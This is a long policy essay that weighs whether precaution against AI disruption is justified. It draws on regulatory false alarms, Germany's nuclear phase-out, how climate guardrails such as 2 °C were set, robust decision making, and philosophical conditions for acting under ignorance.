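Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5 per cent, but this doesn't measure how often precautions prove unnecessary. The list came largely from critics of regulation, so it leaves out precautions that nobody complained about. The 11 unregulated alarms should not count either way. More importantly, the result depends on the 32 undecided cases. Assuming regulators acted in all 32, false alarms would make up 4 of the 64 real, false and undecided cases (6 per cent) if every undecided risk proves real, and 36 of the 64 (56 per cent) if none does.

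The verdicts are also open to dispute. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of the study but objected that it classed many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. The objection has some merit, since the study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could check it.

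### When the precaution does the harm

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they suspended the programme.

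The disease affected only about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated. It became a serious problem because the precaution reached so many people. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided the injuries. Officials rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long if an epidemic began.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a larger example. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how much each power station would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Nuclear output fell by 53 terawatt-hours a year, and hard coal alone replaced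 more than half of that. The paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed 1,100 people a year and that the policy cost a net $12 billion or so a year.

They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. The phase-out brought closures forward to 2022 from an assumed 2032, at a total cost of about $250 billion over 21 years. The Fukushima accident cost $750 billion by high estimates, so the closures would have paid for themselves only if Germany had otherwise faced at least a one in three chance of such an accident. One estimate they cite gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so by that estimate its own risk over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most.

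The number of deaths is much less certain than the direction of the effect. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths halved, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000. Even 540 deaths a year would add up to several thousand by 2017.

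In Japan the harm came partly through prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) found that electricity became more expensive after the reactors stopped, so people used less of it and more died in very cold weather. They estimate that within four years these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident. Most of the deaths they attribute to the accident came from another precaution, the evacuation, which killed an estimated 1,232 people. Radiation is projected to kill 130 people eventually, though that number would have been higher if nobody had left.

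Germany's reactor closures would not add to Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, because reactor accidents are a real risk. Their count covers whether a danger existed, but a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good. The German government had a specific threat model, but it misjudged the size of the risk and the harm from the coal that would replace the reactors. A pause in AI would raise similar questions about what people would do in the meantime and whether less careful developers would take over.

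### What regulators knew when they acted

The best-known success came from a mechanism that scientists had worked out in advance. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks the gas apart and frees a chlorine atom, which then reacts in two steps:

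Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom released from a CFC can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on international limits in 1987. The 1974 theory that CFCs would deplete ozone had not predicted the hole, which depends on further reactions on icy clouds. Regulators knew which chemicals to restrict and roughly why, but not how severe the damage would be or where it would appear first.

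Warnings have sometimes come before anyone understood how a substance might cause harm. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos because they saw that workers who breathed the dust became ill, long before anyone could explain how the fibres cause cancer. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant to humans.

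Understanding the mechanism did not prevent false alarms either. Officials in 1976 knew how influenza spreads. Corn blight returned in 1971, as some had expected, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The alarms over saccharin and irradiated food were based on effects in animals. Four cases are too few to show which kind of evidence leads to false alarms more often.

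However, knowing how a harm occurs can make a much less restrictive precaution possible. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, but they can form cancer-causing compounds (nitrosamines). In 1978, instead of banning nitrites, the US government required producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction that forms nitrosamines. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines and still protected against botulism.

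Almost all of the 88 alarms are about a suspected harm from a particular substance, product or event. The alarm about genetically modified organisms comes closest to covering a whole technology, and Hansen and Tickner count that case as undecided. The record of precaution therefore offers little direct evidence about what happens when a government takes precautions based only on the size and speed of a change.

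## How climate policy acted without trusting its models

Of these cases, climate policy comes closest to precaution without a trusted forecast. Governments agreed to limit global warming while scientists and economists still disagreed widely about how much damage it would do. In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) went further and asked what the right policy would be "if we had no reliable models".

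### The case without models

Their answer takes up less than a page and runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has only one planet and could not reverse a mistake that affected all of it, so even a very small chance of such a mistake is unacceptable.
2. A large change to the environment leads into territory for which no statistics exist, so a lack of evidence of harm is not reassuring.
3. In a system that people understand poorly, harm depends on the dose and grows more than in proportion to it.
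4. Once someone has shown that the effect is large enough to matter, those who deny the danger have to prove that there is none.
5. Carbon dioxide (CO2) has passed that test, so the world should reduce its emissions whatever the models predict.

This reasoning is much the same as that of the disruption argument. It makes distrust of models a reason for caution, because people who think the models are worthless cannot use them to rule out a disaster. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read agrees that unreliable models could be wrong in either direction, but he adds two conditions. Science has to indicate a real possibility of very large harm, not just a logical one, and the benefit of taking the risk has to be relatively small.

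The condition about benefits is hard to meet. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so their total benefit is enormous. The benefit is small only for emissions that people could avoid by getting the same energy from another source. The total benefits of AI may also be very large, so a defender of AI precaution would have to argue that people would lose little by waiting a year for the next model.

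The step about dose is more secure for warming than for AI. Suppose the temperatures in a town follow a bell curve, and doctors call a day dangerously hot if it is three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average. About one day in 740 is that hot. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, such days become 4.6 times as common, and if it rises by a full one, 17 times. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues report a similar pattern from climate simulations in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, with six times as many very hot days worldwide after 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as many after 2 °C. Temperature also rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted, so a harm that is convex in warming is convex in emissions too. With AI, the choice of dose can change whether harm is convex, as the example of computing power showed.

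Demanding proof that a change is harmless is a weaker step in the argument, because nobody can prove this about a large change to a complex system. If governments demanded such proof, they would have to forbid every large change, including a rapid end to fossil fuel use.

### Whether the remedy is also a large change

Steep cuts in emissions would disturb a system on which everyone depends. The climatologist Judith Curry raised this objection to an earlier and longer paper on precaution by Taleb, Read and others. They had warned against trying to prevent harm by adding interventions, because the side effects may create new dangers. They preferred to remove whatever activity causes the threat. Curry took this as an argument against new restrictions on energy. Taleb and his co-authors could reply that burning less coal removes an activity without adding an intervention.

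Burning less coal keeps the atmosphere closer to its earlier state but moves the economy further from its own. The argument that larger departures from a known state are riskier therefore applies to emissions cuts as well. Cutting emissions by 1 per cent a year keeps an economy close to familiar conditions, but cutting them by 40 per cent in a few years does not. So the argument supports early, gradual cuts much better than sudden ones. For AI, it would favour holding back a system that nobody uses yet over withdrawing one that hospitals already rely on.

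Curry also denies that warming threatens ruin. She argues that it would benefit some regions and harm others, and that urgent emissions cuts make sense only if humanity faces ruin. Her point about ruin exposes a gap in the argument from scale, since an effect can be very large without making recovery impossible. But her conclusion is too strong, because a loss doesn't have to be total to justify large sacrifices to avoid it.

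### A limit taken from past climates

Norman and colleagues called for lower emissions but did not say how low. Others had been working on that question for forty years. The economist William Nordhaus (1975) remarked in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* that a world 2 or 3 °C warmer would be outside the temperature range of the last several hundred thousand years. Otto and Held (2022), in *Targets in International Climate Policy*, count this as a very early argument for a temperature limit. The argument contains no estimate of damage, although Nordhaus later became famous for weighing the costs of warming against the costs of preventing it.

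Such a limit depends on how far back one looks. In 1987, members of Germany's physical and meteorological societies argued that temperatures had varied by no more than 1.5 to 2 °C since the last ice age. From this shorter record they derived a stricter limit of 1.5 °C.

Rijsberman and Swart (1990), in *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, drew on the judgement of about 25 scientists who met in Rotterdam. They proposed two warming limits with different levels of risk. According to Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*, they thought warming above 1 °C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems, and that the risk of grave damage would increase quickly above 2 °C. They saw scientific uncertainty as a reason to review the targets periodically, but not to delay policies that would help meet them.

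The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of scientists who advise the German government, gave the most explicit derivation in WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first UN climate conference. The council started from the global average temperature in the warmest period between recent ice ages, which it put at 16.1 °C. It added a margin of half a degree. With a temperature of 14.6 °C before industrialization, this leaves room for:

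16.1 + 0.5 − 14.6 = 2 °C

Otto and Held point out that the council did not justify the half-degree margin. Without it, the limit would have been 1.5 °C, so the margin accounts for the whole difference between the two limits that governments later argued about.

### A limit on speed

The council also wanted to limit how fast the temperature rises, but the past was less help here. It assumed that society could bear climate damage of at most 5 per cent of world economic output a year. In the council's climate models, a doubling of CO2 by the end of the twenty-first century meant warming of 0.2 °C per decade. Most published estimates put the damage from such a doubling at only 1 to 2 per cent, but they left out droughts, floods, storms and interactions with other environmental problems. The council therefore judged that the real damage would be close to 5 per cent, and made 0.2 °C per decade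 the limit.

*The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, gives more detail on the method and calls this step an "expert evaluation". It adds that West Germany was transferring a similar share of its output to East Germany each year in the early 1990s, which had brought the country to the edge of what it could afford. The limit on the level of warming thus came from a physical record, but the limit on its speed came from the kind of damage estimate that sceptics distrusted most. That is awkward for the disruption argument, which depends mainly on speed.

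The two limits also interact, because the council expected people and ecosystems to adapt less easily as the temperature approached its ceiling. In the version by Petschel-Held and colleagues, the permitted speed falls during the last degree of warming:

permitted speed = 0.2 × √(2 − warming so far)

The permitted rate of warming is still 0.2 °C per decade when warming reaches 1 °C. It falls to 0.1 °C per decade at 1.75 °C and to zero at 2 °C.

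Limits of this kind are guardrails, set in advance without calculating the damage on each side. The council treated the climate as something to steer rather than predict, and worked backwards from the guardrails to the emissions that would keep the climate within them. Total future emissions could not exceed about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, or perhaps 2,000 billion with other plausible values in the model. Either way, emissions had to fall almost to zero over several centuries. If they kept growing as before, the climate would reach the guardrail in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years. The council recommended that cuts begin after about five years and continue at just under 1 per cent a year for more than 150 years.

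These calculations still required a model of the climate, though a simple one. Otto and Held describe a chain of causes that runs from emissions to CO2 in the air, trapped heat, higher temperatures, lost crops and finally lost money. Policymakers who use a temperature limit have to trust the links from emissions to temperature, but they don't have to estimate how much harm the warming will do.

### The line that governments drew

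European Union environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996. World leaders acknowledged it in Copenhagen in 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 committed almost every country to stay "well below" it. The agreement also mentions efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Small island states had demanded that lower limit since 2008 because they expected rising seas to destroy some of them at 2 °C. Climática reports that a UN review with more than 70 experts found the science on 1.5 °C "less robust" but still advised governments to set the limit as low as they could.

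| Year | Who | Limit on warming | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Nordhaus | 2 to 3 °C above the temperature at the time | Range of several hundred thousand years |
| 1987 | German physical and meteorological societies | 1.5 °C | Range since the last ice age |
| 1990 | Rijsberman and Swart | 1 °C or 2 °C, depending on the risk accepted | Danger to ecosystems |
| 1995 | WBGU | 2 °C, and 0.2 °C per decade | Warmest recent period plus a margin; cost of damage |
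| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Well below 2 °C, with efforts towards 1.5 °C | Negotiation informed by science |

Knutti and colleagues object that the public believes scientists have identified 2 °C of warming as a safe level, although no scientific assessment ever defended it as one. They regard it as a political consensus on what policymakers considered both achievable and tolerable. They think most physical changes below 4 °C are probably gradual, so no physical threshold at exactly 2 °C separates a safe world from a dangerous one. They still think temperature is the best quantity to limit, because people have measured it for more than a century, understand why it changes and can link it to their own emissions.

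A limit can be useful even if the exact number is arbitrary. No engineer can show that 50 kilometres an hour is safe in a town and 51 is not, but a single number lets drivers and police agree on what counts as too fast. Otto and Held cite researchers who similarly defend the 2 °C limit as a point on which many governments can coordinate. Knutti and colleagues add that a government aiming for 1.5 °C and one aiming for 2 °C would have to do much the same things now, so governments can start before they choose a target.

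Other critics accept the idea of a limit but find this one poorly chosen. The economist Richard Tol considers it too expensive and notes that the European Union appealed to cost-benefit analysis without having done an analysis that supported the limit. Oliver Geden and Niklas Höhne, who have both advised on climate negotiations, told Otto and Held that they would prefer a target of zero emissions. A factory owner can understand zero, but nobody can tell from a global temperature what a particular factory has to do. A rule that AI must not change society faster than institutions can adapt would have the same weakness, because no single company could tell from it when to stop.

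### Measuring the speed

The Paris Agreement limits the level of warming but not its speed. Knutti and colleagues suspect that limits on speed have received too little attention. They also explain that such limits are hard to use because natural fluctuations strongly affect the rate of warming over short periods.

A dispute in 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf subtracted the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a recurrent warming of the Pacific, from five records of global temperature. They then used a computer to find when the trend changed most, which was 2013 or 2014 in all five records. The rate of warming rose from about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s to between 0.34 and 0.42 °C per decade after the change, depending on the record. When they fitted a smooth curve instead of two straight lines,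 the latest rate was only 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, finds the methods generally sound but warns that the raw temperatures show no detectable acceleration and that the correction for natural fluctuations is uncertain. He adds that climate models, on average, also show warming speeding up in recent years, from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade. In a comment on his article, Foster noted that even the low estimates are now around 0.24 °C per decade.

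All of these estimates exceed the German council's limit, and the gap is wider after accounting for past warming. Foster and Rahmstorf's fitted trend implies about 1.4 °C of warming by the end of 2024, for which the formula above gives a limit of only 0.15 °C per decade. Their main method yields a warming rate more than double that.

Climate policy is a good precedent for agreeing on a limit without an agreed forecast of damage, but a poor one for keeping to that limit. Scientists also took about twelve years to detect a change of speed in one of the world's best-measured quantities, and they still disagree about how large the change is. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely too, so a speed limit for AI would probably have the same problem.

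### Robust decision making

Guardrails are one way to act when experts disagree about the right model. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed, is another. Instead of choosing the best model and then the best policy for it, analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in many models:

1. They write down the options and what would count as failure.
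2. They generate many plausible futures by varying whatever people disagree about, without saying how likely each future is.
3. They calculate how every option performs in every future.
4. They search the failures for conditions that they have in common.
5. They revise the most promising option to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

Suppose a coastal town doesn't know how far the sea will rise. The invented costs below, in millions, include construction and flood damage. An option's "regret" is how much more it costs in a given future than the cheapest option would.

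| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 60 | 200 | 150 |
| High wall now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Low wall that the town can raise later | 20 | 40 | 65 | 20 |

The low wall is best in only one of the three futures but never does badly, so the town can choose it without agreeing on any probabilities.

Robert Lempert, David Groves and colleagues at RAND applied the method in the 2000s to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a dry and fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. They ran the agency's 25-year plan through several hundred futures. The plan tended to become very expensive when rainfall declined, climate change reduced the region's imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground to refill local wells, all at the same time. The researchers found that the agency could avoid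 most of these failures if it immediately saved more water, kept checking its supplies, and expanded recycling and storm water capture when it needed to. Its managers could adopt this strategy without agreeing on how likely a dry future was.

Agencies have used robust decision making mostly to adapt to local changes in climate, and it did not produce the 2 °C limit. It still needs models. To see whether a water plan would fail, for example, analysts need a description of how rainfall affects wells. They can also miss a danger that none of their scenarios includes. Applied to AI, the method would require many threat models instead of one, so it would suit someone who distrusts any single forecast but not someone who refuses to describe any pathway to harm.

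The low wall works only if the town notices the rise and finishes the extra building in time. If a large rise came too fast for that, the low wall would cost 20 million and might leave 180 million of flood damage, for a regret of 150 million. The high wall would then be the more robust choice. Waiting to see what happens and then responding is attractive under uncertainty, but rapid change weakens that plan and strengthens the disruption argument for acting in advance.

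### What was in doubt and what was not

Distrust of climate models can mean doubt about their physical forecasts or about estimates of economic damage. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises models that put a price on climate damage. One study for American business leaders forecast violent crime and property prices in individual counties up to 2100. Even forecasts of regional weather varied widely, with twelve models predicting anything from a 60 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise in England's summer rain by the end of the century. The article argues that, with every uncertainty included, the economist Nicholas Stern's influential estimate of damage cannot show that action is urgent, nor can Nordhaus's show that it can wait.

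But the article does not dispute that emissions are warming the planet, and it concludes that theory and observation give strong reasons to act. Scientists knew about the basic effect long before there were computer models. In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote found that a glass cylinder of CO2 grew hotter in sunlight than one of ordinary air, and in 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall began to measure how gases absorb radiant heat. Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 that doubling CO2 would cause 5 or 6 °C of warming, which is not far above the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later considered likely.

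Past climates provide a separate check. At the coldest point of the last ice age the earth was about 5 °C colder than before industrialization. Larger ice sheets reflected more sunlight and the air held less greenhouse gas, which together deprived each square metre of the earth's surface of about 6.5 watts. Doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts. If the climate responds to warming as it did to cooling, a doubling should therefore raise the temperature by:

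5 × 4 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 3 °C

The result falls in the middle of the IPCC's range and doesn't depend on a simulation of the future. Its inputs are uncertain, but mostly for different reasons than computer forecasts are.

Norman and colleagues relied on this knowledge more than their question suggests. They require someone to show that an effect is large enough to matter, and physicists had shown this for CO2 by working out how the gas traps heat. Their case therefore used a known mechanism, though it didn't use forecasts of damage. The philosopher Henry Shue requires an understanding of the mechanism before acting without probabilities.

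Researchers have measured less of the chain from cause to effect for AI than for climate. They can show that AI prices are falling and that models complete longer tasks, but they disagree about how these changes affect society. Economists argued mostly about how bad 4 °C of warming would be, because few expected it to be good for the world on balance. With AI, people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it will make the world safer or more dangerous.

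### How AI differs from the climate

A limit requires a measurable quantity, and CO2 is an unusually convenient one. It mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from China warms the planet as much as a tonne from Norway. A tonne emitted in 2030 will also have roughly the same effect as one emitted in 1990. Computing power is measurable too, but what developers can do with it keeps changing. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap will allow what would have required a cap eight times as high at the start. However, climate policy's single measure was itself partly invented. Frank Rijsberman recalls that the most heated debate in Rotterdam was over whether to combine all greenhouse gases into one measure, which is now standard practice. Researchers might yet agree on a comparable measure for AI, but it would have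 to account for progress in methods as well as the number of chips.

The climate also has a natural baseline. Nordhaus and the German council used several hundred thousand years of temperatures to identify a range that ecosystems had survived. Knutti and colleagues caution that such a range is less informative about people, who have better technology than their ancestors but also have to feed billions more. AI has no comparable record. Every new technology is outside past experience when it first appears, so a rule against leaving the known range would have stopped vaccination as well as nuclear weapons. An institution can still use its own history as a baseline, but that would justify a limit only on what reaches the institution, not on AI as a whole.

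The slower pace of warming gave governments time to improve crude precautions. Otto and Held describe how European countries first agreed to cut sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by a flat 30 per cent. After further research on its effects, they replaced the flat cut with limits based on how much sulphur each ecosystem could absorb. Forty years passed between Nordhaus's remark and the Paris Agreement. If *AI 2027* is right, a precaution that takes decades to refine would be no use for AI. But faster change also produces evidence sooner. The effects of a model released in January may be visible by summer, whereas the warming from today's emissions will last for centuries. Both considerations favour limits that governments can introduce quickly and revise often.

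How much people lose from a precaution may depend most on the available substitutes. People use coal for light and heat, which they can also get from wind, sunlight or nuclear power. If electricity from coal costs 50 dollars a megawatt-hour and electricity from wind costs 60, giving up coal costs 10 dollars a megawatt-hour rather than the full value of the electricity. Even a known substitute can be a bad one, as when coal replaced much of Germany's nuclear power. Some uses of advanced AI also have substitutes, such as an older model, a specialised program or a person with more time. But if only the most capable models could find a certain drug, pausing them would forfeit the whole benefit of having that drug sooner.

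## Does precaution need a known mechanism?

Scientists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat, so governments could act on global warming without trusting any forecast of the damage. The disruption argument lacks a comparable known mechanism. Its fifth premise is that a serious risk of irreversible harm justifies burdensome precautions even when nobody knows how the harm would happen. Philosophers who defend precaution under ignorance usually attach conditions to it, and the argument has to meet at least one set of them.

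### What follows from not knowing

In 2023 two popular bloggers drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He adds that people might talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how something could destroy a society than how all its parts will keep working together. The longer they reason about a distant future, he argues, the worse it looks to them.

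None of this shows that AI is safe. Cowen's better argument is that nobody can choose to stay in the world of the recent past. He thinks the long period of slow technological change is ending anyway, and that American dominance may end with it. A society that refuses AI would face upheaval without AI's benefits, which may include help against other existential risks. He also fears that China would gain from an American delay, and sees no prospect of an international agreement. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some.

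Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but few people would conclude that it was harmless.

Alexander looked for a version of Cowen's reasoning that would work. One option is to count the possible outcomes and, if extinction is one of a hundred, give it a probability of 1 per cent. But someone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred peaceful purposes the aliens might have. Another option is to give a danger zero probability until someone proves it is real. Against this, Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied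 the question.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give a statement a probability of 50 per cent. Like counting outcomes, this rule gives answers that depend on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets 50 per cent if the options are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", but 25 per cent if they are extinction, lasting harm, little change and great benefit. Alexander doesn't use this rule for AI. He put the risk of extinction at 33 per cent after long thought, and challenged Cowen to name a figure too.

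Cowen is right that any one detailed scenario is improbable, but many improbable scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. Forty independent routes to catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance each give a total of 33 per cent, while forty with a chance of one in 100,000 each give about one in 2,500. We don't know how many routes there are or how likely each one is, and that ignorance doesn't justify either Cowen's calm or alarm based on the disruption argument.

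Alexander's reply doesn't refute Cowen's point about the alternative. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether anyone would board a plane that might be unable to land, and he answers, in effect, that nobody can stay at the airport. Alexander shows that uncertainty is no reason to expect a safe flight, but he doesn't show that waiting is safer.

### Three sets of conditions

Ignorance justifies precaution only with a further principle, and three proposals for that principle have shaped the debate. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reserve precaution for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, takes his conditions for precaution from John Rawls's theory of justice. Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, requires knowledge of how the harm would come about instead of its probability.

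| Proposal | What has to be true | Fears it is meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues | The harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible; nobody has shown with near-certainty that the action is safe | Local harm, or harm that people can repair |
| Gardiner | No reliable probabilities; little to gain above the minimum that precaution secures; unacceptable worst outcomes; realistic outcomes | Fanciful harm, or harm that is costly to avoid |
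| Shue | Massive loss; a well-understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating; non-excessive costs | Harm with no known mechanism |

### Ruin that can spread

Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin are unacceptable because people repeat them. Ruin is a loss that can't be recovered, as when a gambler loses everything and has to stop playing. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once will probably survive, but taking it 10,000 times brings a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and endless repetition makes ruin certain. Taleb and colleagues also treat the loss as infinite because it lasts for ever, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

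They don't apply this reasoning to every large danger. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, at least on a small scale, because an accident does most of its damage locally. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread across the world. By 2014, almost 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified.

Their principle is closer than the others to the disruption argument's fifth premise. They hold that analysts can determine whether a risk is systemic by studying how the system's parts connect, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. If they are right, tight coupling alone could justify precaution.

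But people may be able to recover even when connections let trouble spread widely. If every hospital used the same AI model to schedule operations, a fault could reach all of them within a minute, and engineers might repair it by the evening. For modified crops, Taleb and colleagues name a step that nobody could undo, crossbreeding with wild plants. AI has irreversible steps too. For example, once a developer lets people download a model, nobody can recall every copy. But a permanent release need not lead to ruin. To show that it could, a defender of precaution has to describe what people would do with the copies.

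The arithmetic of repeated risk also assumes that the risk stays constant, which ignores what people learn between exposures. If the first exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and learning halves the risk each time, the total chance never exceeds 2 in 10,000. But each new AI model may be more dangerous than the last, in which case ruin would come sooner than a constant risk implies. Whether the risk falls or rises depends on facts about the models that the principle leaves out.

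### Little to gain from going ahead

Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that they should use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In most situations this rule is far too cautious. Between a gamble that pays 1 or 2 and one that pays 0 or 100, maximin selects the first. That makes sense only if 0 is intolerable, 1 is enough to live on and nobody knows the odds. Gardiner uses conditions like these to limit precaution. In an earlier article, *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he also required the feared outcomes to be realistic.

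The forecasters' disputes suggest that AI meets the condition about missing probabilities, and human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. It is much less clear whether people have little to gain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this condition would confine the principle to trivial cases, and that climate policy would fail it because cutting emissions costs so much money. Gardiner answers that a large sum can still buy things that matter little. Suppose the world could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life, and the only drawback was that people got their luxuries two years later. Those luxuries might be worth a fortune, but people could reasonably care little about the delay.

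A one-year wait for the next AI model is different because some of AI's benefits are not luxuries. If an AI-designed drug would save 200,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year means 200,000 people die whom it would have saved, and those people had no secure minimum to fall back on. Gardiner's condition is therefore more plausibly met for a short delay than for a long ban, and for models that write advertisements than for models that design drugs. Defenders who rely on it have to say which uses they would restrict.

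There is a further difficulty for a precaution against an unknown danger. Gardiner's example assumes that the precaution removes the worst case. Suppose instead that catastrophe remains possible either way:

| Option | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | 90 |
| No delay | 0 | 100 |

Maximin gives no reason to delay here, because the worst outcome is the same with or without a delay. Even a delay that halved the chance of catastrophe would make no difference, since maximin ignores probabilities. To justify delay with maximin, a defender has to show that it would rule out the catastrophe, which is hard without knowing what would cause it.

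A less extreme rule avoids the tie. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes how decision-makers can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. She distinguishes ambiguity-averse people, who assume the worst about probabilities they don't know, from risk-avoidant people, who care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds exactly. For example, a risk-avoidant person might value an even chance of 0 or 100 at only 25, by giving three quarters of the weight to the 0.

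Buchak thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. The choice matters to the disruption argument because its defenders often justify caution by citing distrust of forecasts. This appeal to ambiguity would lose force if the forecasts improved, even if the better forecasts confirmed a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A risk-avoidant defender would still want precaution in that case because of how bad the disaster would be.

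### The anti-paranoia requirement

Shue observes that a danger nobody can quantify may still be likely. But he doesn't want people to act on every imagined danger, so he requires what he calls threshold likelihood. Scientists must understand the mechanism that would cause the loss, and they must observe that the conditions for it are accumulating. He calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". If the loss would also be massive and prevention would not cost too much, he argues that people should reduce the danger until further reductions become too expensive or good evidence shows that it was improbable.

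Shue uses the West Antarctic ice sheet to show why he doesn't want to wait for a numerical probability. Studies published in 2014 found that the ice sheet's collapse was under way and irreversible, though most of it would probably take another two or three centuries. The thinning that started the collapse may have begun several decades before 1996. The last chance to prevent a disaster can therefore pass long before the disaster happens, and before most people notice.

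Defenders of the disruption argument can make the same point about AI, since a fast change leaves less time between the last chance to prevent a harm and the harm itself. But in the case of the ice sheet, someone understood the mechanism early. The glaciologist J. H. Mercer had reason to expect stronger warming near the poles, so in 1978 he warned that continued use of fossil fuels could melt the West Antarctic ice sheet. Someone who knew only that the economy was changing very quickly would have had no reason to study the ice sheet.

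Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for action, not necessary. A precaution that fails them may still be justified in some other way, so failing them would not refute the disruption argument. But the argument could no longer rely on Shue's particularly well-defended reasoning and would need other support.

### Whether a generic mechanism is enough

Shue requires people to understand how a loss would occur, but not which event would start it, so a generic mechanism could qualify. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives an example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system looked healthy and nobody saw a reason for stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, one shock could bring down many banks at once.

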